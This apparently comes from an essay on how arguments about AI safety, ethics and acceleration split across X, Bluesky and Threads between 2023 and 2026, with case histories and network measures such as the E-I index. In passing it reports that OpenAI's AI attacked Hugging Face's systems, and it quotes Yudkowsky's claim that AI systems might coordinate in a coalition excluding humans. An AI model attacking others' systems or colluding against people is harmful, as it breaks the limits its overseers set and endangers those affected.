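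Gruber (2026), who quoted Masnick's thread, had a similar experience. He had argued against watermarking AI text (hiding a detectable signal in a chatbot's choice of words) because he thought it must make the prose slightly worse. Readers elsewhere disagreed with him about how much worse it would be, or whether anyone would notice. On Bluesky, he said, people mostly told him that AI text was gibberish anyway and that he must be worried about getting caught using it. He thought being sceptical about AI on X caused far less trouble than calling it useful on Bluesky.

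Not everyone who discussed AI on Bluesky felt this way. Around the end of 2025, one user who had discussed it there for more than a year said the site's AI community numbered in the thousands, including engineers, professors, policy people and some who expected AI to end in disaster. The user advised newcomers not to begin with "I know Bluesky doesn't like AI, but", since this tended to provoke the hostility they expected. The user agreed that things could get nasty, usually when a large anti-AI account quoted a small one to its followers, which is close to what had happened to Yan.

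Academics in general took a new interest in X in the summer of 2026. In Times Higher Education's *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?*, the media scholar Josh Shepperd said this showed how fragmented academic social media had become, not that the old community was back. He compared X to a skyscraper built over the cemetery that was Twitter. If he is right, researchers who return to X to argue about AI may not find the people they used to argue with.

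### Threads

Threads is far bigger than Bluesky. Meta announced in June 2026 that Threads had half a billion monthly users (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users*). On Meta's earnings call on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said Threads had overtaken X in monthly users but gave no new number.

Ehsan (2026) collected the available figures in *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*. The January estimates in the table come from Similarweb, and Fischer and Mills quote them.

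| Measure | Threads | X |
|---|---|---|
| Daily mobile users, 15–21 September 2025 | 130.2 million | 130.1 million |
| Daily mobile users, October 2025 | 128.2 million | 124.7 million |
| Daily mobile users, January 2026 | 141.5 million | 125 million |
| Daily web users, October 2025 | 7.6 million | 141.7 million |
| Daily mobile users in the US, October 2025 | 16.6 million | 21.4 million |
| Companies' own totals, 2026 | 500 million a month (June) | About 550 million "users" (March) |

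The last row compares different things, because the stock market filing that gave X's total didn't define "users". X had often claimed 600 million. The daily figures are outside estimates, and adding the mobile and web rows would count many people twice. But X had nearly 19 times as many web users as Threads, so comparing only phone use makes Threads look more dominant than it was.

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company launched Threads, and he posted there as well as on X. Because Meta owned Threads, his use of it is weak evidence of whether other researchers found it useful. His opponents were mostly elsewhere. Yudkowsky, who had argued with him on Twitter a few months before the launch, kept posting on X.

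Nobody seems to have counted technical arguments about AI on Threads, but Zuckerberg's behaviour suggests that it isn't the main place for them. In 2026 he began posting again on his X account, which had been largely dormant since 2009. *Threads might be bigger than X, says Zuckerberg* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his explanation that many of the AI industry people he wanted to reach were still active on X. He puts the same posts on both platforms. Threads competes with X and has half a billion users, so he would probably not say this publicly if he could reach the same people there.

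The way Threads grew probably affected how machine learning researchers used it. Many of its users arrive through Instagram, so they are likely to start with the friends and celebrities they already follow there, while a machine learning researcher's professional contacts were on Twitter. Threads users' preference for phones may also matter slightly, since papers and code are easier to check on a computer.

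A large audience doesn't help much with a specialist question. A post about a new training method might reach 100,000 people on Threads, 20 of whom understand the subject, and 5,000 on X, 200 of whom do. If each specialist has a 2% chance of replying, the researcher who posted it can expect 0.4 expert replies on Threads and four on X. After a few months of this, the researcher may keep copying announcements to Threads but will argue on X.

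### What happens when one side leaves

Selective departure happens when people on one side of an argument are more likely to leave a site than people on the other. It can make both the site they leave and the one they join more uniform, even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose 600 AI company staff and 400 critics of the industry argue on X. Then 300 critics and 60 staff leave X for Bluesky. The remaining critics are badly outnumbered, so half of them leave too. Meanwhile, 40 of the staff on Bluesky get tired of hostile replies and return to X.

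| Stage | Critics' share on X | Critics' share on Bluesky | Staff–critic pairs on the same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 40% | – | 240,000 |
| After the first moves | 16% | 83% | 72,000 |
| After the second moves | 8% | 95% | 36,000 |

At the start, all 600 staff share a site with all 400 critics, so 240,000 pairs of staff and critics could run into each other. By the end, 85% of those pairs no longer share a site. A newcomer to X would meet about 12 staff for every critic and might think the critics had lost the argument, while someone new to Bluesky would find hardly anyone from the industry and might think nobody sensible worked in it.

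The second round of moves resembles what AI developers said after the dispute over the dataset and what Masnick heard in 2026. The first round has some support too, since academics in the humanities joined Bluesky at about twice the rate of those in engineering and computer science. But we don't know how many critics of the AI industry stopped using X. If the people in the example had opened Bluesky accounts but kept reading and replying on X, all 240,000 pairs would still have had a site in common. Most of the researchers described here kept their X accounts.

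Blocking can also stop people on the same site from replying to each other. If 200 of the critics on Bluesky subscribe to a list that blocks all 20 remaining staff, 4,000 of the 7,000 critic-staff pairs there can no longer reply to each other.

AI safety researchers don't fit neatly into the example, because they criticise AI companies and have mostly stayed on X. In his first month of posting on Bluesky, Greenblatt disputed Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 and complained that most companies wouldn't say whether they train on the reasoning their models write out. He had said his Bluesky posts would be copies of his posts on X. If ethics scholars leave X and safety researchers stay, company staff will still see plenty of criticism there, but more of it will be about losing control of AI and less about bias, surveillance or the treatment of workers.

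## Case records of AI safety argument on X, 2023 to 2026

Most company staff and AI safety researchers kept using X, where they soon had new opponents. After ChatGPT turned AI into a large business and a political issue, investors, accelerationists and eventually the White House joined the argument. Ethics scholars, who were central to the PULSE dispute in 2020, have played only a minor part in the best-known arguments since then.

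### LeCun and Yudkowsky, April 2023

Three months before Musk renamed Twitter, LeCun and Yudkowsky argued there about whether people should describe smarter-than-human AI as a threat to humanity's existence. LeCun thought describing it that way was dangerously irresponsible. Mowshowitz (2023) copied the exchange to LessWrong in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* because he hadn't seen anyone else preserve it. The transcript also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum.

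LeCun's position had changed little since the 2019 Facebook debate. Around this time he called it "preposterous" to think that intelligent systems would inevitably want to dominate people. He said that somebody would have to design them that way, and that designers would obviously do the opposite. He also compared advanced AI to corporations, which can do things no single person can and which societies control through corporate law.

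Yudkowsky answered that a corporation isn't much like a superintelligence because "humans really scale very poorly". He argued that a crowd with spears can overrun one person with a spear, but the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a large team led by four grandmasters. He also doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann. A LessWrong reader who otherwise preferred Yudkowsky's case thought the chess example was badly chosen, because a chess team can make only one move at a time, while a company building cars can do thousands of things at once. The reader thought most economic work scales more like the crowd with spears. Mowshowitz relayed a different objection, that the East India Company, one of the first large corporations, had raised armies and conquered a large part of the world.

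The argument then turned to personal accusations that had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that Facebook, where LeCun was a leading employee, had contributed to a lot of teenage depression, though he admitted that this wouldn't excuse his own conduct.

One reader raised the better question of how much warning people would get and whether companies like Meta would stop. In another exchange that Mowshowitz added to the transcript, LeCun said the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first design for a very powerful system is unsafe. If companies notice the problem and stop in 99 out of 100 such cases, the chance of deploying an unsafe system is 0.3%. If they stop in only half, it is 15%. LeCun and Yudkowsky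 could therefore agree on how hard the technical problem is and still disagree greatly about the danger.

In the Facebook debate, Bengio asked for direct answers and summed up both sides, but nobody did this in 2023. Mowshowitz called LeCun's corporate law argument "Obvious Nonsense", accused him of bad faith, and promised to stop covering him unless his views or his importance changed. Some readers were fairer to LeCun. One explained that he had a rough plan for building advanced AI from parts engineers could understand and test, and so saw AI safety as something like aviation safety. Another thought LeCun was very unlikely to answer such a long post, and suggested writing a short explanation of why his approach might fail. Copying the exchange made it easy to find, but it also moved the argument to a forum where most readers already leaned towards Yudkowsky.

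LeCun was also still arguing on Facebook, where he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, thought AI had any significant chance of killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that Hinton had called extinction "not inconceivable". LeCun answered that he doubted Bengio was worried about a sudden, uncontrollable takeoff. This exchange was more useful than the one about teenagers, because anyone could check what Bengio and Hinton had said.

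The charge that AI warnings harm people's mental health came up again when a Twitter user shared messages from a Discord group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. One member described "months of grief" and another had trouble sleeping and eating. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair*, these messages prompted LeCun and François Chollet, an AI researcher, to attack "doomers", and Chollet compared them to an end-of-the-world cult. The distress seems real and is a good reason to talk about extinction carefully. But the Twitter user chose which messages to share, so they don't show how common such distress was. The people who wrote them also took no part in the conversation about them.

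### The rise of e/acc

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) started on Twitter in May 2022, before Musk owned it, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in a tweet that the user later admitted was partly a joke. Its name makes fun of effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records some of the first reactions, including several people asking what e/acc was. Gebru, an ethics scholar, called the movement's supporters "absolutely bonkers", but having an opponent in common doesn't seem to have brought her and the AI safety movement any closer.

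The movement's supporters soon included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Some supporters added "e/acc" to their display names, which advertised the movement in every reply they wrote. In December 2023, Forbes identified the man behind the BasedBeffJezos account as Guillaume Verdon, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google (Fortune, 2023), said in Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media had to "engineer it to be viral".

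The founders' stated views were milder than many of their posts. Verdon and another founder, who used the name Bayeslord, said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord said he didn't want to see one more tweet claiming otherwise, but also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The provocative posts won e/acc followers, but the musician Grimes warned the founders during a live audio discussion on Twitter in March 2023 that they were frightening people at non-profits, who would push for regulation in response.

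### Leahy and "Beff Jezos"

In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company and wanted strict limits on AI development. As a student, Leahy had copied GPT-2 and then decided not to release it. In the podcast episode, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader and Doomer*, they talked for several hours about entropy, competition, and whether governments or companies should be trusted with so much power.

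*On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a LessWrong post by a supporter of AI safety, describes three versions of Verdon. One made reasonable claims and asked Leahy questions that had no good answers. Another kept switching between a modest claim and a much stronger one. The third was abusive and appeared only on Twitter, not in the debate. Leahy and the post's author both thought that they and Verdon had similar ideas of how the world works, despite large disagreements about what to do.

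The goodwill didn't last, and on X Verdon described Leahy as grandstanding and went back to posting memes. He also took up a claim that Leahy had called for violence. Leahy had said in the debate that societies limit competition, and that those limits ultimately depend on a state that can use force. The post's author thought this was an unwise way to put it, but found no threat in it. Verdon had noticed the remark during the debate and hadn't seemed very worried by it.

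The same two people behaved differently in two settings, so a simple difference in personality can't explain the contrast. But the settings differed in several ways at once. On the podcast, Verdon had a single opponent who could immediately ask what he meant, while on X he was writing for people who followed him for the jokes. He had also agreed to the debate in advance and may have been on his best behaviour. And the account comes from an opponent, who found Verdon's feed painful to read.

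Readers of the post were worried about their own side. One saw a "culture-war-like tribal conflict" starting between e/acc and the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism, mainly on Twitter. The reader thought LessWrong users had stayed out of earlier culture wars fairly well, but were more vulnerable this time because they cared about AI and about what outsiders thought of it. The reader proposed that LessWrong users on Twitter publicly correct bad arguments against e/acc whenever they would have corrected a similar argument against themselves.

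Another reader said that nobody could have a meaningful exchange on Twitter and that people should avoid it completely. A third disliked Leahy's combative public manner and thought AI safety did better with friendly, thoughtful representatives. These two suggestions are hard to reconcile with the first reader's, since somebody has to be on the site to correct the record. If the friendliest people stay away, the AI safety side will look more combative than it is.

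### The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no details. People on X quickly offered their own explanations. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, followed what investors and founders posted that weekend, while the full reason for the dismissal still wasn't public.

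On Saturday afternoon Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread that led back to Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance with a ridiculous stunt. Verdon replied that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised people to make sure their company boards were friendly to e/acc. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Musk, wanted Altman back, a board of founders and investors, and an end to OpenAI's non-profit structure.

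Unlike in Leahy's case in 2019, strangers on X spread an explanation they couldn't verify. A pseudonymous account, the founder of a small company and a billionaire all repeated it. The board members, who were in a position to know whether it was true, said almost nothing in public. Many OpenAI employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, wrote on X that he regretted doing so. Altman returned within a week of his removal.

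X probably didn't decide the outcome. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which mattered far more than Andreessen's posts. But many people first heard of the conflict between "doomers" and "accelerationists" that weekend, and heard about it from one side. Far fewer people remember a much calmer exchange on X between Yudkowsky and Adam D'Angelo, who was also on the board. D'Angelo asked for the best arguments against the idea that many AI systems could keep each other in check. Yudkowsky answered that they might well do so, but by forming a coalition that left humans out.

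### SB 1047, 2024

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Supporters included Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. LeCun, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) also lists critical letters from Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders.

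The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, compared the fight to the rival gangs in *West Side Story* and said he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, found plenty of quarrelling and sarcastic memes on social media. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." His followers could tell from this which side to take, though he hadn't mentioned anything in the bill.

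Opponents' better objections were that the bill was vague and that it regulated models instead of what people did with them, which might make developers liable for changes a customer had made. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face didn't fit well into either camp, telling a reporter that making developers more accountable was a good aim but that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies and groups of researchers.

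Wiener replied to his opponents in a letter dated 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), which addressed claims the two firms had made through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. He insisted that the state could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe had then happened. Andreessen Horowitz answered on 2 August with *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which argued that the bill would discourage investment and weaken the United States. A month between replies is very slow by the standards of X, but each side at least responded to what the other had written.

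X gave an inaccurate impression of how much support California's SB 1047 had. *AI's Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law* said that on X it felt as if everyone in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. But Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had approved, and support was also strong among tech workers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. The bill passed the state assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

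A minority of opponents can produce this gap by posting more often than supporters. Suppose 1,000 people in Silicon Valley care about the bill, with 600 in favor and 400 opposed. If each supporter posts about it once and each opponent posts ten times, 87% of the posts will be against it.

Astral Codex Ten thought that Andreessen Horowitz had got most of the attention on Twitter, but that other opponents of the bill might have had more influence with Newsom before the veto. It mentioned Ron Conway, an investor who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. The blog openly supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from the campaign. If it is right, the public argument on X and the private one that led to the veto involved partly different people.

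The campaign also brought AI safety people into contact with groups they had rarely worked with, mostly away from X. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, and socialist magazines covered it sympathetically. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host from the effective altruism community, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should now join unions and AI ethics campaigners behind a broader bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, hoped they wouldn't. He thought AI safety people were mostly pro-technology and would find better allies among people like him. Nobody in the exchange spoke for the ethics campaigners.

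### The AI industry's group chat

By September 2026, Fischer and Mills described X as a live group chat for the AI industry. In their view, X had stayed relevant by becoming more niche. The industry also took some of its vocabulary from X. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in an X post, which means having an AI write software while paying little attention to the code.

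Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to support open models, and John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, also joined. They used X partly for announcements, which needn't involve argument. A chief executive who posts a statement and ignores the replies reaches an audience without really engaging with it.

There is a stronger case that researchers at Chinese AI labs widened the conversation. China blocks X, but many of them use it to explain their models to readers abroad. Fischer and Mills, citing Wired, think this helped make open models popular. These exchanges are some of the clearest evidence that X connected groups that would otherwise have had little contact, but a Chinese engineer describing a new model and an American developer trying it out may never discuss safety.

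Companies were also buying media outlets where people discussed AI. OpenAI acquired TBPN, a live technology show that streams on X, reportedly for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The show's audience was small compared with cable television's but included many AI insiders.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon posted a seven-tweet thread. He had just resigned from Anthropic, and had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself.

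Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the first post at 159 million views two days later. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million on 13 September. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike had received in 2024 when he quit OpenAI, where he led work on controlling very advanced AI. Most of the views came within two days, and by 25 September the total had reached only 173 million. These numbers don't show how many people read Coxon's argument, because one person can account for several views and many people scroll past the posts they see.

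#### From the post to the chief executives

Coxon's post spread further after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His reply got another 41 million views. Unlike a former employee, who may have a grudge, Hubinger had every reason to protect his employer. He had also been saying similar things for years to much smaller audiences, including in a 2022 talk.

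Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported on both posts within hours. Fortune ran an Associated Press story, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), on 10 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a proposal for slowing AI development. paddo thought this exposed the real dispute, which was that Amodei still planned to keep building even though he and Coxon largely agreed about the danger.

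Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, so X did not simply set the news agenda. Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the chance of human extinction is too low to be worth discussing, also guessed that Coxon had asked AI safety groups in private chats to share the thread. He called this ordinary "opportunistic media coordination" and said there was no sign of a mass political campaign. Nobody, including Coxon, seemed to expect the scale of the reaction.

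X also doesn't explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Leike, who was more senior and posted on the same site. Newton and Lambert both point to what had happened in between: AI had become far more capable, Anthropic was worth $965 billion, and earlier in the year OpenAI's AI had attacked Hugging Face's systems. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wasn't very impressed by Coxon's post at first because, unlike most of the public, he had seen so many similar warnings.

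Coxon's case connected people who rarely answer each other. He was a junior researcher, but within a week his claims had drawn public responses from a senior colleague, his former chief executive and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Altman and Musk also endorsed work on ways to pace AI development. But Congress had other reasons to act, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which Senator Josh Hawley was investigating.

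#### The backlash

Critics quickly attacked Coxon's credibility. Two days after the post, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Lambert saw people on X trying to discredit Coxon with details about his account and personal life, and thought they were wrong about him. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options. This makes it less likely that he quit for money, but doesn't show whether his predictions are right.

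The criticism then widened to the whole AI safety movement. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a study for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a while and spiked right after Coxon resigned.

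Many of the busiest accounts were linked to the AI industry or the government. They included staff of industry-funded political groups, people at Andreessen Horowitz, the hosts of the *All-In* podcast, and the White House. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

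The critics made much the same accusation in reverse, saying that wealthy donors were paying for the warnings about AI, either to promote left-wing politics or to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Johnston conceded that many AI safety groups were well funded and deserved scrutiny, but he argued that the description fitted the accusers equally well. Johnston isn't neutral, because he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer oversight of AI companies.

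His data show that people with industry ties were prominent in the backlash, but they are weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. He chose the accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had such ties. People who independently disliked a huge news story would also be expected to produce a spike in posts after it. Lambert's explanation of Coxon's side, that people with shared interests can seize an opportunity without a central plan, works here too.

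Similar wording would be better evidence, and Johnston had looked for it before. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, in January 2026, he pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Researchers could check both sides of the Coxon argument the same way, by counting how often accounts posted nearly identical text within a few hours of each other. They could also compare accounts with industry ties and accounts without them. If both groups' posts increased equally fast, the ties would explain less.

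The backlash also affected how people engaged with AI safety arguments. By Johnston's count, much of what followed resembled calling Hubinger a member of a cult, which mostly tells other people not to listen to him and doesn't require discussing AI, as answering his estimate of 10% would. The argument about liability law, however, was a real policy argument that AI safety supporters could have answered.

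### Why this group stayed on X

Fischer and Mills attribute X's hold on AI insiders largely to timing. AI researchers and technology executives were already an influential group on Twitter when Musk bought it, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So when the race to build AI began, the people in it already followed each other there. Anyone who left in 2023 would have given up their contacts just as those contacts became most valuable. Newcomers such as Huang and the Chinese researchers then strengthened the network effect.

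This explanation fits what happened in other fields. Ecologists also had a busy network on Twitter in October 2022, but their field had no comparable boom, and many of them later moved to Bluesky. The comparison is imperfect because ecologists probably also differ from AI company staff in their politics and in how much they dislike Musk.

AI ethics scholars became less visible on X than AI safety researchers, even though they were also well connected on Twitter in 2022 and ChatGPT made their subject more important too. Timing and existing connections therefore don't fully explain the difference. One possible reason is that X suits people whose careers or investments depend on the AI industry. A company researcher may find a job or a collaborator there, while a scholar of surveillance has less to gain from staying. The fight over SB 1047 fits this explanation, since opponents of the bill dominated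 X while most Californians supported it. Paid priority for subscribers and a feed that favours mutual follows may add to the effect.

But X didn't silence critics of the industry. Coxon attacked two of its biggest companies and reached a larger audience than almost any executive could. All five camps in *AI discourse analyzed*, including the people who expect AI to kill everyone, had prominent accounts on the site. Like the executives, Coxon and Hubinger had worked inside the industry, so X may favour insiders more than any particular opinion. If an outsider had written the same seven posts, perhaps no one at Anthropic would have felt a need to reply.

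People who use X to follow AI can also easily mistake these insiders for the public. In 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home, and a few days later two other people shot at the door. Nobody was hurt. Most prominent AI safety figures, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks, but jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that the reaction on Instagram was different.

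## Measurements of contact between groups

Researchers have counted tweets about AI ethics, exchanges around a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, citations of papers shared on Twitter, and papers that safety and ethics researchers wrote together. Nobody seems to have counted replies between AI safety people and ethics scholars before and after Musk bought Twitter.

### The E-I index

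Krackhardt and Stern proposed a simple measure of separation in 1988, the E-I index. It takes the number of contacts between groups (E, for external), subtracts the number within groups (I, for internal), and divides by the total:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index ranges from −1, when every contact is within a group and the groups are completely separate, to +1, when every contact is between groups. Hanneman and Riddle's *Introduction to social network methods* notes that researchers can calculate it for a whole network, one group or one person.

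In an invented example, groups A and B have 100 members each and use the same site. In one month, members post 300 replies within A, 300 within B and 400 between the groups, so the index is (400 − 600) / 1,000, or −0.20.

Half of B, chosen at random, then moves to another site, and nobody uses both. Replies between the groups fall to 200. Replies within A stay at 300. Replies within B fall from 300 to 150, because the other 150 were between people who no longer share a site. Of the remaining 150, 75 are among the people who stayed and 75 among those who moved. Across both sites, there are now 450 replies within groups, so the index is (200 − 450) / 650, or about −0.38.

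The index falls only to −0.27 if half of the people who join the new site also stay active on the old one. The outcome also depends on who moves. Suppose B has ten bridging accounts, which take part in 220 of the 400 replies between the groups but are no more active within B than its other members.

| What happens | Replies between groups | Replies within groups | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 400 | 600 | −0.20 |
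| A random half of B moves, and nobody uses both sites | 200 | 450 | −0.38 |
| Half of B joins the new site, but half of those people use both | 300 | 525 | −0.27 |
| Half of B moves, including all ten bridging accounts | 100 | 450 | −0.64 |
| Half of B moves, but all ten bridging accounts stay | 300 | 450 | −0.20 |

The last row has the same score as the first, although the groups exchange a quarter fewer replies. Replies within groups also fell by a quarter, and the index measures only the balance between replies within groups and replies across them. A study should therefore report the number of replies as well as the score.

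The measurement should cover both sites. After the random move, a researcher would get −0.30 from the old site alone and −1 from the new site alone. A second account adds contact between the groups only if its owner replies to people there.

### Comparing a score with chance

Group sizes affect the index even when people don't care whom they talk to. If 90% of the people in a discussion work at AI companies, 10% are ethics scholars, and everyone replies at random, about 18% of replies will be between the groups and 82% within them, for a score of −0.64. The score is the same as when all ten bridging accounts left, even though nobody here prefers their own group.

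The score rises with the number of groups. In Hanneman and Riddle's example, a network of organisations exchanging information has 50 ties between three types of organisation and 14 within them, which gives a score of +0.56. With three types, most of an organisation's possible partners belong to another type, so part of that score would have arisen by chance.

The usual remedy is to redistribute the ties at random thousands of times, keeping the groups and the number of ties the same, and see how often chance produces a score as extreme as the real one. *The E-I index uncovered* (2025), a workshop abstract, argues that researchers often misinterpret these tests. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) instead uses the adaptive E-I index, which compares the density of ties (the share of possible ties that exist) within and between groups, so a group doesn't look closed just because it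 is large.

*Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight measures of separation, including both versions of the index. Random networks scored high on all eight. On one measure, which runs from 0 (no polarisation) to 1 (maximum), Twitter conversations about a British election debate scored 0.57, while shuffled versions of that network averaged 0.27. A Finnish network scored 0.68, below the 0.74 average for its shuffled versions. Adjusting the measures for the scores of shuffled networks made them 38% to 220% better at distinguishing polarised networks from others.

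The problem arose partly because software had chosen the groups by looking for the best way to split each network in two, and such software can find a convincing split even when the connections are random. Researchers studying the AI debate could avoid this by sorting people by employer or field before looking at their replies. They would still need the comparison with chance, because group sizes affect how many replies would cross between groups at random.

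The index also treats hostile and friendly replies alike. LeCun and Gebru's quarrel over PULSE would count as contact between machine learning and AI ethics, and more angry replies would make that contact appear greater.

### Tweets and conversations

*Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the volume and topics of tweets about AI ethics, but not who was talking to whom. It covers 539,743 English-language tweets from 2015 to 2022 that carried AI ethics hashtags. The number of tweets was low in 2015 and 2016, grew from 2017, peaked in early 2020, fell a little that year and then stayed fairly steady. The team suggests that the pandemic drew people's attention away. Software sorted the tweets into seven broad topics, and over 90% fell under "Legal & Ethical", which is unsurprising because the tweets were selected by AI ethics hashtags.

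These data show that people were discussing AI ethics on Twitter long before Musk bought it, but they stop about two months after the purchase, too early to track what happened later. They also exclude anyone who didn't use the hashtags, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and people replying in the middle of an argument have little reason to add one. The team analysed subjects, places and sentiment, but not replies or follows, so an E-I index can't be calculated from the results.

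A study of the 2023 pause letter comes closer to measuring contact between groups. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. For *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) collected tweets about ChatGPT and large language models from 15 March to 12 April 2023, before they lost free access to Twitter's data. Replies, mentions and reposts linked 1,323 accounts.

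The number of tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm" jumped on 28 March, when the letter became widely known, and returned to normal the next day. Reposts of a few influential accounts made up much of the increase. The average tone of the tweets barely changed over the four weeks. A one-day burst of reposts is better evidence that people noticed the letter than that they argued about it.

Jess and Bayhan also traced how far influence might have spread from Musk, who had signed the letter, and from Altman. For each man, they counted everyone who interacted with him, then everyone who later interacted with those people, and so on. They counted 799 accounts for Musk and 708 for Altman, and most of the network was in both groups.

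The links between these accounts can be very weak, so they don't necessarily form one large shared conversation. Suppose Ann mentions Musk in a tweet, Ben later reposts a different tweet of hers about ChatGPT, and Cara replies to Ben. All three count as within Musk's reach, although Cara may have seen nothing by him or about him. Musk hadn't tweeted directly about the letter.

The study therefore measures a mixture of conversation and attention, since a reply is part of a conversation but a repost or a mention needn't be. Its two labelled teams are Musk's and OpenAI's, so it doesn't measure contact between safety and ethics. But the data include the type of each interaction, so someone could keep only the replies, sort the accounts by field and calculate an E-I index for those four weeks. That index would still miss any argument about the letter in which people wrote "AI" without mentioning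 ChatGPT or language models.

Interviews suggest that talking across groups is difficult in any case. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They list communicating across groups as one of four main challenges people face in making sense of AI. The groups include friends and family as well as colleagues, so this isn't specifically evidence of a rift between safety and ethics. The study measures which ideas people use to discuss AI and doesn't track who exchanged them with whom.

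### Shared papers and citations

A post can draw attention to a paper without starting a conversation. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share new machine learning papers with large audiences. For each shared paper, they looked for one the account hadn't shared, from the same year and the same conference or journal, on a close topic and by similarly prominent authors. They found matches for 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki.

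| Account | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers |
|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 |

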